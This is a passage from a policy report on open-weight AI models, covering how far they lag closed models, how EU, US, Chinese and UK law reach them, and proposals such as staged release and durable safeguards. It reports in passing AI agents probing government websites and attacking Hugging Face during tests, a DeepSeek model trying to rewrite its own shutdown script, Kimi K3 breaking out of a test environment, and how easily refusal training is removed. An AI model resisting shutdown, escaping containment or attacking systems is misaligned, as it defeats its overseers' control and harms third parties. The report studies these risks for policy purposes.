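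**Closed developers pull ahead.** Closed developers could widen their lead by outspending open developers or by keeping their best models private. If they tripled their compute advantage over two years, open models would fall about six months further behind, and the open frontier's growth would slow to around 10.5 points a year. Chinese chips are unlikely to close the compute gap soon. Based on figures in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 25 times as many low-precision operations a second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT.

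AI agents that help with research could add to the advantage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

That answer allows a rough estimate of the effect on the lag. If 70 units of compute with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, agents are equivalent to 1.43 times the compute. With the tenfold yearly gain in training efficiency estimated earlier, this is worth:

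log₁₀(1.43) = 0.155 years, or just under two months

Open developers have agents too, so the difference between them and OpenAI should be smaller than that. But the survey measured what researchers believed in one autumn, and OpenAI found that median spending on agents per researcher had risen by 62% in a month. If agents keep improving and the best ones stay inside the companies that build them, two months could soon be an underestimate.

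Public scores would only partly reveal this scenario, because the lag can appear to shrink while companies keep their best models private. An early sign of the spending version would be a Chinese flagship model launching more than six months behind on the Progress Index. The three flagships that Raschka lists launched two to four months behind.

The pauses of 2026 make it conceivable that closed developers will slow down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August in the training that prepares models for release. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites. Anthropic also stopped some riskier training for several weeks that summer. None of these pauses stopped closed frontier development for long. By 27 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was already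 available.

A two-week pause by every closed developer would narrow the gap by only about half a point. A longer one would have a clear effect, but it would reach the gap and the lag at different times. Suppose that both frontiers rise by 14 points a year, open models trail by six months, and all leading closed developers then stop for three months:

- The gap falls from 7 points to 3.5 by the end of the pause.
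- The lag stays at six months at first, because open models are still passing levels that closed ones reached before the pause.
- Six months after the pause began, open models pass the level at which closed ones stopped, and the lag drops to three months.

In this example, defenders lose half their preparation time for capabilities above that level, because the pause delays closed models while open-weight models gain each capability on the same date as they would have without it. Open developers would probably slow down as well, since they would have fewer new methods to copy and no stronger models to distil, and hazardous open-weight models would then arrive later.

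Whether a pause helps defenders therefore depends on the work they need to do. Software makers who rely on the newest closed models to find flaws would lose time with those models. Defenders who mainly need to install known fixes or replace old systems would lose nothing, and they would gain time if open developers also slowed down.

Six months without a closed model setting a new record would be an early sign of a real slowdown. Companies withholding their best models would produce the same pattern, so outsiders would also need to know whether training had stopped.

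## Which laws reach an open-weight model, and how quickly

The European Union is the only major jurisdiction whose law clearly requires the developer of a strong open-weight model to look for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights. The United States leaves open-weight models out of its voluntary tests, China's generative AI rules deal mainly with online services and their content, and Britain has no law on frontier models. But the EU's rules have a large gap because they use training compute to identify risky models, and at least two of the four open-weight models that set records in the ten months after the rules took effect were below the threshold.

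Governance keeps up with an open-weight model only if a rule or test takes effect before the developer publishes the weights. A later fine may make the developer more careful with its next model, but it doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. The standard for closed models can be less strict because their developers can fix faults after release.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good test case because it is a strong, recent Chinese model. Moonshot announced it in October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to t3n's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Moonshot met that deadline, and the table shows what each government probably required of it before then.

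| Jurisdiction | Duties before publishing the weights | Penalty for ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, keep documentation | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; order to withdraw the model |
| United States (federal) | None | None |
| California | None, because the model used too little training compute | None |
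| China | Security assessment and filing for a public service in China; possibly export registration | Warning or suspension of the service |
| United Kingdom | None | None |

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Every model near the open frontier passes this test easily. The company that develops a model and offers it in the EU under its own name must follow the rules, wherever the company is based. Offering the model for download is enough, so Moonshot has duties in Europe even without an office there.

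All such companies must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products with it. Companies from outside the EU need a representative there.

Developers of open-source models can skip the last three of these duties. To qualify under Article 53 of the Act, they must license the model so that anyone can use, change and pass it on, and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission reasons that open models help research and are already fairly transparent. Recital 104, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, keeps the duty to summarise the training data because publishing the weights does not reveal it.

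Many open-weight models would not qualify for the exemption. The law firm Slaughter and May says a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with very many users to obtain a separate licence. Moonshot requires very large operators of Kimi K3.1 Pro to obtain a separate licence, so it probably cannot claim the exemption. Meta could more plausibly claim it for Muse Glimmer, which has a standard open-source licence.

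### Models with systemic risk

No open-source licence helps if a model has what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. The developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce serious risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model from theft and tampering

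Some of these duties are poorly suited to open weights. Protecting weights from theft matters only until the company releases them, and Moonshot may never hear about an incident on a server it does not run. The first two duties are the most useful for open models because a developer can carry out both before release.

The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this category. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if that model is about as capable as the most advanced ones. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

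A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, but they end if the developer convinces the Commission that the model is not dangerous despite its size.

Compute, not publication, triggers the duties, so they can start while the model is still in training. In principle, this is early enough for them to apply before open weights are released. But although a developer must notify the Commission, it doesn't need permission to publish and doesn't have to wait for a reply.

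### Whether the leading open models crossed the threshold

Several of the best open-weight models were trained with well under 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, which set the open record in December 2025, used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that Kimi K2.5, which took the record in January 2026, used 5.8 × 10²⁴. GPT-4, from 2023, used about 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, but it scores more than 20 points lower than either model on the ECI.

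GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 set the other two records in this period, and neither has a published compute estimate. If Moonshot built Kimi K2.6 on top of Kimi K2.5, the extra training would have had to increase total compute by more than 70% to cross the threshold.

Kimi K3, from July 2026, is probably above it. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* reports that the model has 2.78 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained on, but a standard approximation shows how many it would take to reach the threshold:

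training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights per token, so its estimated compute implies about 30 trillion training tokens. With the same amount of data, Kimi K3 would have used about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is nearly twice the threshold and close to ChinaTalk's figure for the largest Chinese training run. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about the same size as Kimi K3, so the presumption probably covers it too.

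The EU's compute threshold therefore missed some of the best open-weight models for most of a year, then probably caught them when they grew. It could miss strong open-weight models again if training becomes about ten times more efficient each year. Another company could then match Kimi K3 in mid-2027 with around 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

The number of models above the threshold keeps rising because companies are spending more on training. Epoch AI identified 33 in one count, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more models over time and still miss an efficient model that is more dangerous than many of those it covers.

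Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's success had led EU officials to consider changing the threshold. Raising it would leave fewer models to supervise, but a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ might already exclude Kimi K3. Lowering it to 4 × 10²⁴ would have covered both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, along with many weaker models.

Designating models by capability is better in principle, but the Commission needs evidence of what a model can do, and that evidence usually appears after release. The Commission does not seem to have designated any open-weight model this way yet.

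Companies that offered a model in the EU before 2 August 2025 also have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. These models include DeepSeek R1 and the first Kimi K2, whose weights will have been public for about two years or more by then.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order changes and issue fines. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

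The office used these powers for the first time on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent two sets of formal requests for information. One asked developers of advanced models about safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission has not named them, so it is unclear whether Moonshot has received a request.

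The most advanced cases concern closed models. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks by their AI agents. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had not yet found a breach or imposed a sanction when it sent the questions.

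The AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. The attacks in those cases happened during tests, and Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore consider the Act inapplicable to them. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission's powers are weakest before release, the only time it could prevent harm from an open-weight model.

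When a developer sells access to a model before releasing its weights, regulators have a short time to act before the release, because a hosted service also counts as placing a model on the market. Kimi K3 launched 11 days before its weights were published, but the Commission could not have acted in that time because its enforcement powers began six days after the weights were due. Even with those powers, it would have needed to work much faster than it did in August, when it took almost four weeks to send its first questions.

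The possible fine is modest for a start-up. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. For Moonshot, that would be less than 1% of the $2 billion it reportedly raised. An order to withdraw its models from Europe could cost Moonshot more in lost customers, but people who already had the weights could keep using them.

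The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026).

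Staffing may be less of a problem for open-weight models than for AI in general. In 2025, developers released about 12 open-weight models that scored within 5 points of the record for open models. CAISI took 22 days to test GLM-5.2. At that rate, one team could test all 12 in about 264 days. Getting access to models before their weights are public is harder. Chang (2026) reports in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* that the EU is now testing Chinese models, which helps defenders prepare but comes too late to influence the models' release.

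### The United States exempts open weights

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government tests of advanced AI models. The government can get access to a model up to 30 days before release. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that White House officials finished the detailed framework on 3 August but did not publish it or say which tests it used.

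The next day they told American companies that open-weight models, including Chinese ones, would be exempt from the tests, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua, citing American media, reported that the tests cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. It added that the government could include open-weight models later if they became much more capable.

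The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because finding a flaw before release matters most when nobody can recall the model afterwards. But there are practical reasons for it. Moonshot has little reason to join a voluntary American programme, and the administration wants American companies to publish more open models. Testers can also download an open-weight model without permission, although by then it is too late to change it.

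CAISI was able to test Kimi K3 in July, before the framework existed and before the weights came out, because Moonshot already offered the model as a hosted service. Such tests depend on the developer waiting between launching the hosted service and releasing the weights, which American law does not require.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through the necessary process. This is a good argument against writing a fixed list of tests into law, but a weaker one against a general duty like the EU's, which requires developers to use up-to-date methods and leaves the details open. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, which would also put his open-weight competitors under stricter rules.

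State laws do not fill the gap for Chinese models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025.

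Moonshot's Kimi K3, at about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be at about a fifth of California's compute threshold. None of the Chinese models that had held the open-weight record by May 2026 and have compute estimates would be covered by the law. It would cover xAI's closed Grok 4 if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is right. Moonshot's revenue would matter under the law only once the company trained a model with about five times as much compute as Kimi K3.

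### China and Britain

China's main rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, it must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. If a company breaks the rules, officials can warn it or make it suspend the service.

China's rules require testing before release, but they apply mainly to services inside China and mainly cover risks that matter less to other countries. Webster describes the rules as unusually well developed for political censorship and monitoring. According to The Next Web, he also says they focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the rules put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

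A company could also publish weights for developers abroad without offering a service to the Chinese public. The October 2026 draft on export licences would give officials notice of such a release but would not require proof that the model is safe.

Britain relies on AISI, which can test models but cannot make a developer delay a release. Özcan and colleagues expected the government to introduce an AI bill in 2025 that would probably resemble parts of the EU's law, but no such law seems to have followed. AISI can sometimes produce results before a model's weights are public, as it did with Kimi K3, but Moonshot had no legal duty to act on those results.

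### Years of lawmaking, months between records

Open-weight models set 20 records on the ECI between February 2023 and late May 2026. The table shows how long each law took and how many records these models set in that time. Epoch AI's data end on 28 May, so the counts for periods ending later are minimums.

| Law and stage | Period | Length | Open records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: first proposal to enforcement of model rules | April 2021 to August 2026 | 5.3 years | At least 20 |
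| EU AI Act: Parliament's position on general-purpose models to enforcement | June 2023 to August 2026 | 3.1 years | About 19 or more |
| EU AI Act: model duties to power to fine | August 2025 to August 2026 | 1 year | At least 4 |
| California's frontier AI law: introduction to effect | January 2025 to January 2026 | 1 year | 4 |
| China's generative AI rules: draft to effect | April to August 2023 | 4 months | At least 2 |

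The five years in the first row make the EU look slower than it was, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Three years is a fairer figure. It is still a long time compared with the two months between records on average:

39 months ÷ 20 records ≈ 2 months per record

Governments can move faster, but the faster rules are narrower. China finished its rules in four months, and they cover little beyond hosted services. The White House went from an order to a testing framework in about two months, but the framework is voluntary and excludes open weights.

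The number of records also matters less once a law like the EU's is in force, because its duties apply automatically to any model that crosses the threshold. Each new release only gives the Commission more to check.

Delays in enforcement are more serious. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 all set their records while the EU's duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring them. This one-year gap was deliberate, and the Commission offered to help companies comply during it. But enforcement that starts a year late cannot reach the copies of open weights that people already have.

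New releases do make the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold out of date. As training becomes more efficient, models below it become more capable, so the Commission has to adjust it or designate more models individually. Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* reported in July that Chinese companies were shortening their release cycles. More efficient training would weaken the threshold even if each company released only one model a year, whereas shorter cycles alone would not.

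### Uneven safety practice

Where the law requires nothing, safety depends on each developer. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, which is a plan for managing risks as their models become more capable. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. In SaferAI's tests, the model refused none of the biology or offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. GLM-5.2 did refuse most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, so its behaviour seems to depend on how a user presents the task.

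For an open-weight model, testing matters more than refusals, because users can train refusals away. Z.ai published no framework, so outsiders could not tell what it would have considered too dangerous to release. It was more cautious two months later, when it delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety tests, but it decided the length and content of those tests itself.

Western open developers have been inconsistent too. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral's published framework covered only filtering users' inputs and included no tests for dangerous capabilities.

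Meta has since announced that its independent directors will be able to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, according to Business Standard. Depending on how strict the criteria are, this could restrain a chief executive who wants to release a model too early. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against safety rules. It could help protect a hospital or bank that chooses to use it, but an attacker would leave it out.

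The EU's voluntary code of practice offers a common standard for showing compliance with the AI Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta is still bound by the Act and must convince the Commission that it complies in some other way.

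Chinese model developers were also missing from the roughly 190 signatories of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Huxiu's *欧盟AI法案强制执行 中国大模型企业集体缺席透明度准则签署* (2026). Lenovo was the only Chinese company the article found on the list. The developers' absence suggests that they had not made European compliance a priority by August, although labelling has little to do with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

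### The weakest-link argument

If one country lets its companies publish a dangerous model, people in every other country can download it. The open frontier is the highest capability that any developer is both able and allowed to publish, so strict rules don't affect it unless they cover the leading developer.

Suppose that the best models developers could publish in three countries score 160, 155 and 150, and that the open frontier rises by 14 points a year:

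- If the second and third countries ban publication, the open frontier stays at 160.
- If only the first country bans it, the frontier falls to 155, a delay of about four months.
- If the first and second both ban it, the frontier falls to 150, a delay of about nine months.

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline over security concerns. A month later the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which it said approached Fable 5's performance, and then published the weights. The US order could delay access to Anthropic's model but not the release of a similar one in China.

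China's permissiveness surprised Dean Ball, a former government adviser who now works on strategy at OpenAI. In The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, he attributes 75% of it to a failure to take AI risks seriously and the rest to a shortage of chips for serving customers. Webster more generously suggests that officials have found the risks acceptable so far. If so, China may become stricter without outside pressure once its own systems are at risk.

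One objection is that very few developers can train a model near the open frontier. Only three, all Chinese, published such models in the first five months of 2026. An agreement among a handful of governments could therefore cover almost every important release, which would be impossible for ordinary software. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI similarly told Soares that regulators should concentrate enforcement on the few companies with the most capable models.

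This objection holds for the newest capabilities, but not for long. At a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2026 would take about 2 × 10²³ in 2028. Many companies and universities could afford that, so regulators would have more than a few developers to watch. An agreement among the leading countries could give defenders a year or two, but the countries would have to keep updating it to cover newer models.

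Governments can also use access to their markets to press developers to comply. Moonshot and Alibaba want foreign customers, and the EU can fine them or restrict their models. The EU has some leverage because European companies have been moving work to Chinese models to save money and to avoid depending on the United States. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-design software. A large company like Siemens would probably avoid a model that the Commission had ordered off the market, so Alibaba could keep Siemens as a customer by complying.

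But market pressure is weakest against a developer that earns little in Europe. It could ignore the Commission or stop offering its model there, and people in the EU could still download a copy from elsewhere.

Hosting sites are easier to reach. Hugging Face can remove a file, and cloud companies can stop selling access to a model. This matters more for very large models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because most people who want to use them will need someone else's servers. Neither step would stop a criminal who already has the weights and rents ordinary server space without telling the hosting company what it is for.

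The companies that use a model can be regulated as well, but the EU's rules for them are taking effect more slowly. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, will not apply until December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts will follow in August 2028, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). National authorities, which will enforce much of this legislation, are also behind. Yicai reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

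Most people who modify a model aren't covered by the EU's rules for model developers. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. For Kimi K3, a third would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute. The rule sensibly protects small companies that adapt a model to their work, but someone who publishes a version without safeguards also usually has no duties under this part of the law.

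The weakest-link argument is therefore much stronger for deliberate misuse than for ordinary business use. A European bank has to follow European law wherever its model was made, and regulators can inspect the bank. A criminal group with its own copy of the weights will ignore those rules, so the best chance to limit what it can do with the model is before release, in the developer's home country.

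## Policies proposed for a fast pace of release

Limits on releasing weights work only if the developers of every comparable model accept them. Measures that protect likely targets, such as patching software faster, help whichever company releases the model. Open-weight models match the cyber capabilities of closed ones after four to seven months, which would be enough time for much of the patching. Defences against biological attacks take much longer, so governments would have to start on them before anyone had measured a dangerous capability.

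The main test of each proposal is whether it would still work if developers in a country that had not adopted it released a comparable model every few months. Chinese developers set seven open-weight records between January 2025 and May 2026, about one every two and a half months.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want developers to earn openness by demonstrating safety. Government safety institutes would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish the tests for them. A developer would then write a safety case, which makes a precise claim about a model (for example, that it does not help beginners carry out a certain kind of attack) and gives the evidence for it. The outcome would decide who gets the weights:

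- Anyone could download a model that stayed below the thresholds, as most models probably would.
- Only vetted researchers could download a model that crossed a threshold but was valuable to science. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already control access to sensitive data in this way.
- Other researchers could use a sandbox, a closed environment in which they can experiment with a model without receiving its weights.

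CFG accepts that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. The restricted download is the most fragile part of the plan because one leaked copy would make the model openly available.

Safety is also hard to demonstrate. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Taken literally, CFG's standard could therefore keep every advanced model closed. A workable version would have to specify how much doubt is acceptable, and experts may not agree on that. In two reports on biological misuse that CFG describes, the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND both found that an attacker would still need considerable expertise. But RAND, which mainly studied general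 language models, considered the risk more urgent than the Academies, which studied specialised design tools.

If one country's tiered release rules keep a model closed and a comparable open-weight model comes out in another country, the restriction prevents little misuse and denies the first model's users the benefits of open weights. A tiered system needs a rule for this situation.

### DeepSeek's release policy

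DeepSeek published a risk management policy for its AI models on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each model it might release with the strongest model already available to download and with the leading closed models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that DeepSeek sorts unreleased models into three tiers of risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

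DeepSeek makes the comparison separately in each area, so a model that is mediocre overall can still face strict review for one dangerous skill. It requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test models it is considering for download with its online filters switched off, and may withhold the weights if it cannot show a margin of safety against serious risks. DeepSeek has not said that it will keep any particular model closed.

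Testing without filters matters because a downloaded copy doesn't have them. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. According to ChinaTechNews, the rate was 40% without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them, so a test of the online service alone would have understated how often a downloaded copy might do this.

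The comparison with other models keeps the policy practical, since DeepSeek has little reason to withhold skills that anyone can already download. But it also loosens the standard each time another company publishes a stronger model. If four developers in turn each published a model 3 points above the last, the open frontier would rise by 12 points, close to its actual gain of 13.3 in 2025, although no single release would have added much. Bengio and colleagues warned of this problem with judging models by marginal risk. A fixed limit would avoid it, but a developer that followed one when others didn't would soon fall behind.

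Outsiders also cannot force DeepSeek to follow its policy. The policy's first real test will come when a model that would set a new record fails the review.

### Profiling likely misusers

In June 2026, Zhang proposed that developers describe potential attackers before running their tests, because a statement that a model "could help attackers" means little without saying which attackers. The description would cover six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and available time.

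A model's clear explanations might greatly help a beginner with a laptop and one free month, but hardly help a state laboratory with trained staff and several years. The laboratory might gain more from a model that speeds up expert research. A single test score would not show this difference. A developer that names the attackers it is testing for in advance also cannot switch to a more convenient one after seeing the results. Medical researchers publish their analysis plans before a trial for the same reason.

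The profiles would remain useful when a new model appeared abroad, because a criminal group's budget and skills are much the same whichever model it uses. Institutes in several countries could therefore reuse one profile and compare their results. But better tests do not stop anyone from publishing a model. Zhang leaves the acceptable level of risk and the design of staged release to later work.

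### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model from its own servers and publishes the weights later. In the meantime, the developer can watch how people use the model, let outsiders test it, warn software makers about flaws and, if necessary, cancel the release of the weights. Moonshot and Z.ai released models this way in 2026. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai told organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3.

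Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute but did not try to break into other companies' websites. A developer would want to learn of such behaviour while it could still withhold the weights.

Two weeks is too short for a thorough outside assessment. CAISI took 31 days to test GLM-5.2 and publish the results, so a six-week interval would have left 11 days to act on them. A new model sets the record among open-weight models about every two and a half months, so a developer could usually wait six weeks without losing the lead. If it waited six months, rivals would probably pass it at least twice.

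Short release stages remain fairly useful even if foreign competitors do not adopt them, because software makers still learn what the model can do and the developer can sell access in the meantime. Long stages fail once someone else publishes an equally capable model.

Monitoring an online service also cannot show what people will do to the weights, because users of the service cannot retrain the model as freely as someone with a copy. Testers therefore have to retrain it themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Announcing a release date in advance may make a developer reluctant to cancel, even if tests find problems. DeepSeek's separate approval for weights helps because a successful online launch does not count as permission to publish them.

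### Safeguards meant to survive modification

AISI and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) both point out that anyone with a model's weights can often easily undo its refusal training. Researchers are therefore trying to build protections that last longer. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, try to erase what a model has learned from it (unlearning), or train the model to resist attempts to retrain it. Another idea is to encrypt the weights so that only people with a key can modify the model. Anthropic and AE Studio have also researched training models in modules, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this work promising in a July 2026 statement.

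Evidence that these methods work is limited. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss models stayed below the high-risk threshold, but the models date from 2025 and OpenAI set the threshold itself. Özcan and colleagues call durable safeguards promising but at an early stage, and question whether unlearning can withstand determined retraining.

Filtering training data has limits. Moonshot removed dangerous cyber material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark. A model can probably learn much of what an attacker needs from ordinary programming, since anyone who can find and repair a flaw already understands a good deal about how to exploit it. Filtering may work better for specialised biological knowledge, which a general-purpose model needs less often.

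Other people can also add a skill that the original developer left out, much as Z.ai made GLM-5.2 better at carrying out attacks through further training. Few criminal groups have Z.ai's staff or computers, so a safeguard that made this training necessary would still stop many of them. A useful test would therefore measure how much money, data and expertise it takes to restore a dangerous skill.

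Even a perfect safeguard protects only the model that has it. If restoring a skill in an American model costs $1 million and an equally capable Chinese model already has the skill, attackers will use the Chinese one. This weakens the argument in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) for a national effort to develop safer American open-weight models. Such models would give businesses and researchers a better choice, and foreign developers might copy their safeguards if they became popular, but attackers could still use the alternatives.

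The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would protect companies from some liability if they meet set conditions. If those conditions included independent testing, the policy could encourage American developers to publish models and to do so carefully, but it would have the same limit as Hedlin's policy.

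### What defenders can do in four to seven months

Defenders can repair software and protect laboratories without a foreign developer's permission, but they need to know which threats to expect. They can learn this from closed models, as Firefox's developers did from Mythos Preview.

A rough timetable for one software product, with assumed durations, looks like this:

- Getting access to the closed model: 2 to 4 weeks
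- Finding the flaws: 4 to 8 weeks
- Writing and testing the repairs: 4 to 8 weeks
- Getting most users to install them: 4 to 8 weeks

The whole process takes 14 to 28 weeks. The faster version fits into four months (about 17 weeks), while the slower one takes nearly all of seven months (about 30 weeks). Software makers would have six to nine months if a closed developer gave them access two months before launching the model.

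Getting users to install security patches deserves the most attention, because attackers can now use open-weight models to turn published patches into attacks on users who have not installed them. Automatic updates would help more than spending another few weeks looking for flaws.

Many projects also lack the staff to fix every flaw a model finds. Axios reports that Z.ai's models found flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. A volunteer who maintains a small part of such a system could receive more reports than one person can check. Early access therefore needs to come with money or engineers for the projects that many other products depend on.

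The next table gives rough estimates for a wider set of measures. Only two of the estimates come from sources. The time for a full government test is from CAISI's work on GLM-5.2, and the estimate for pandemic defences is from Anthropic.

| Measure | Likely time | Within 4 months? | Within 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a well-staffed product that updates automatically | 3 to 4 months | Yes | Yes |
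| Replace old systems in hospitals or factories | 1 to 5 years | No | No |
| Update an existing DNA-order screening system | 1 to 2 months | Yes | Yes |
| Make DNA-order screening compulsory | 1 to 3 years | No | No |
| Run a first set of tests on a new open-weight model | 1 to 7 days | Yes | Yes |
| Complete and publish a full government test | About 1 month | Yes | Yes |
| Build defences against a new pandemic virus | Several years | No | No |

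DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order. Screening means checking each order for sequences from dangerous organisms and confirming that the customer has a legitimate use for them. It can stop a dangerous order regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. But a customer can look for a company in a country that does not require screening, and screening cannot stop a biological attack that needs no synthetic DNA.

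Testing a model on the day of its release costs surprisingly little. AISI gives a model five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt:

70 × 5 × 2.5 million = 875 million tokens

That would cost about $400 at AISI's estimated rate for GLM-5.2 of $46 per 100 million tokens. Ten attempts at one cyber range would add $460. It is harder to have servers and staff ready and to check the results before publishing them. An institute could release a short first result within a week, as AISI and CAISI did for Kimi K3, and a fuller one later.

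Such a test would come too late to prevent the release, but it would help defenders decide which repairs were most urgent.

### The case for openness

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many others argued for open release in a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They accepted that open weights bring "real and distinct risks" but said that restricting them would create other dangers.

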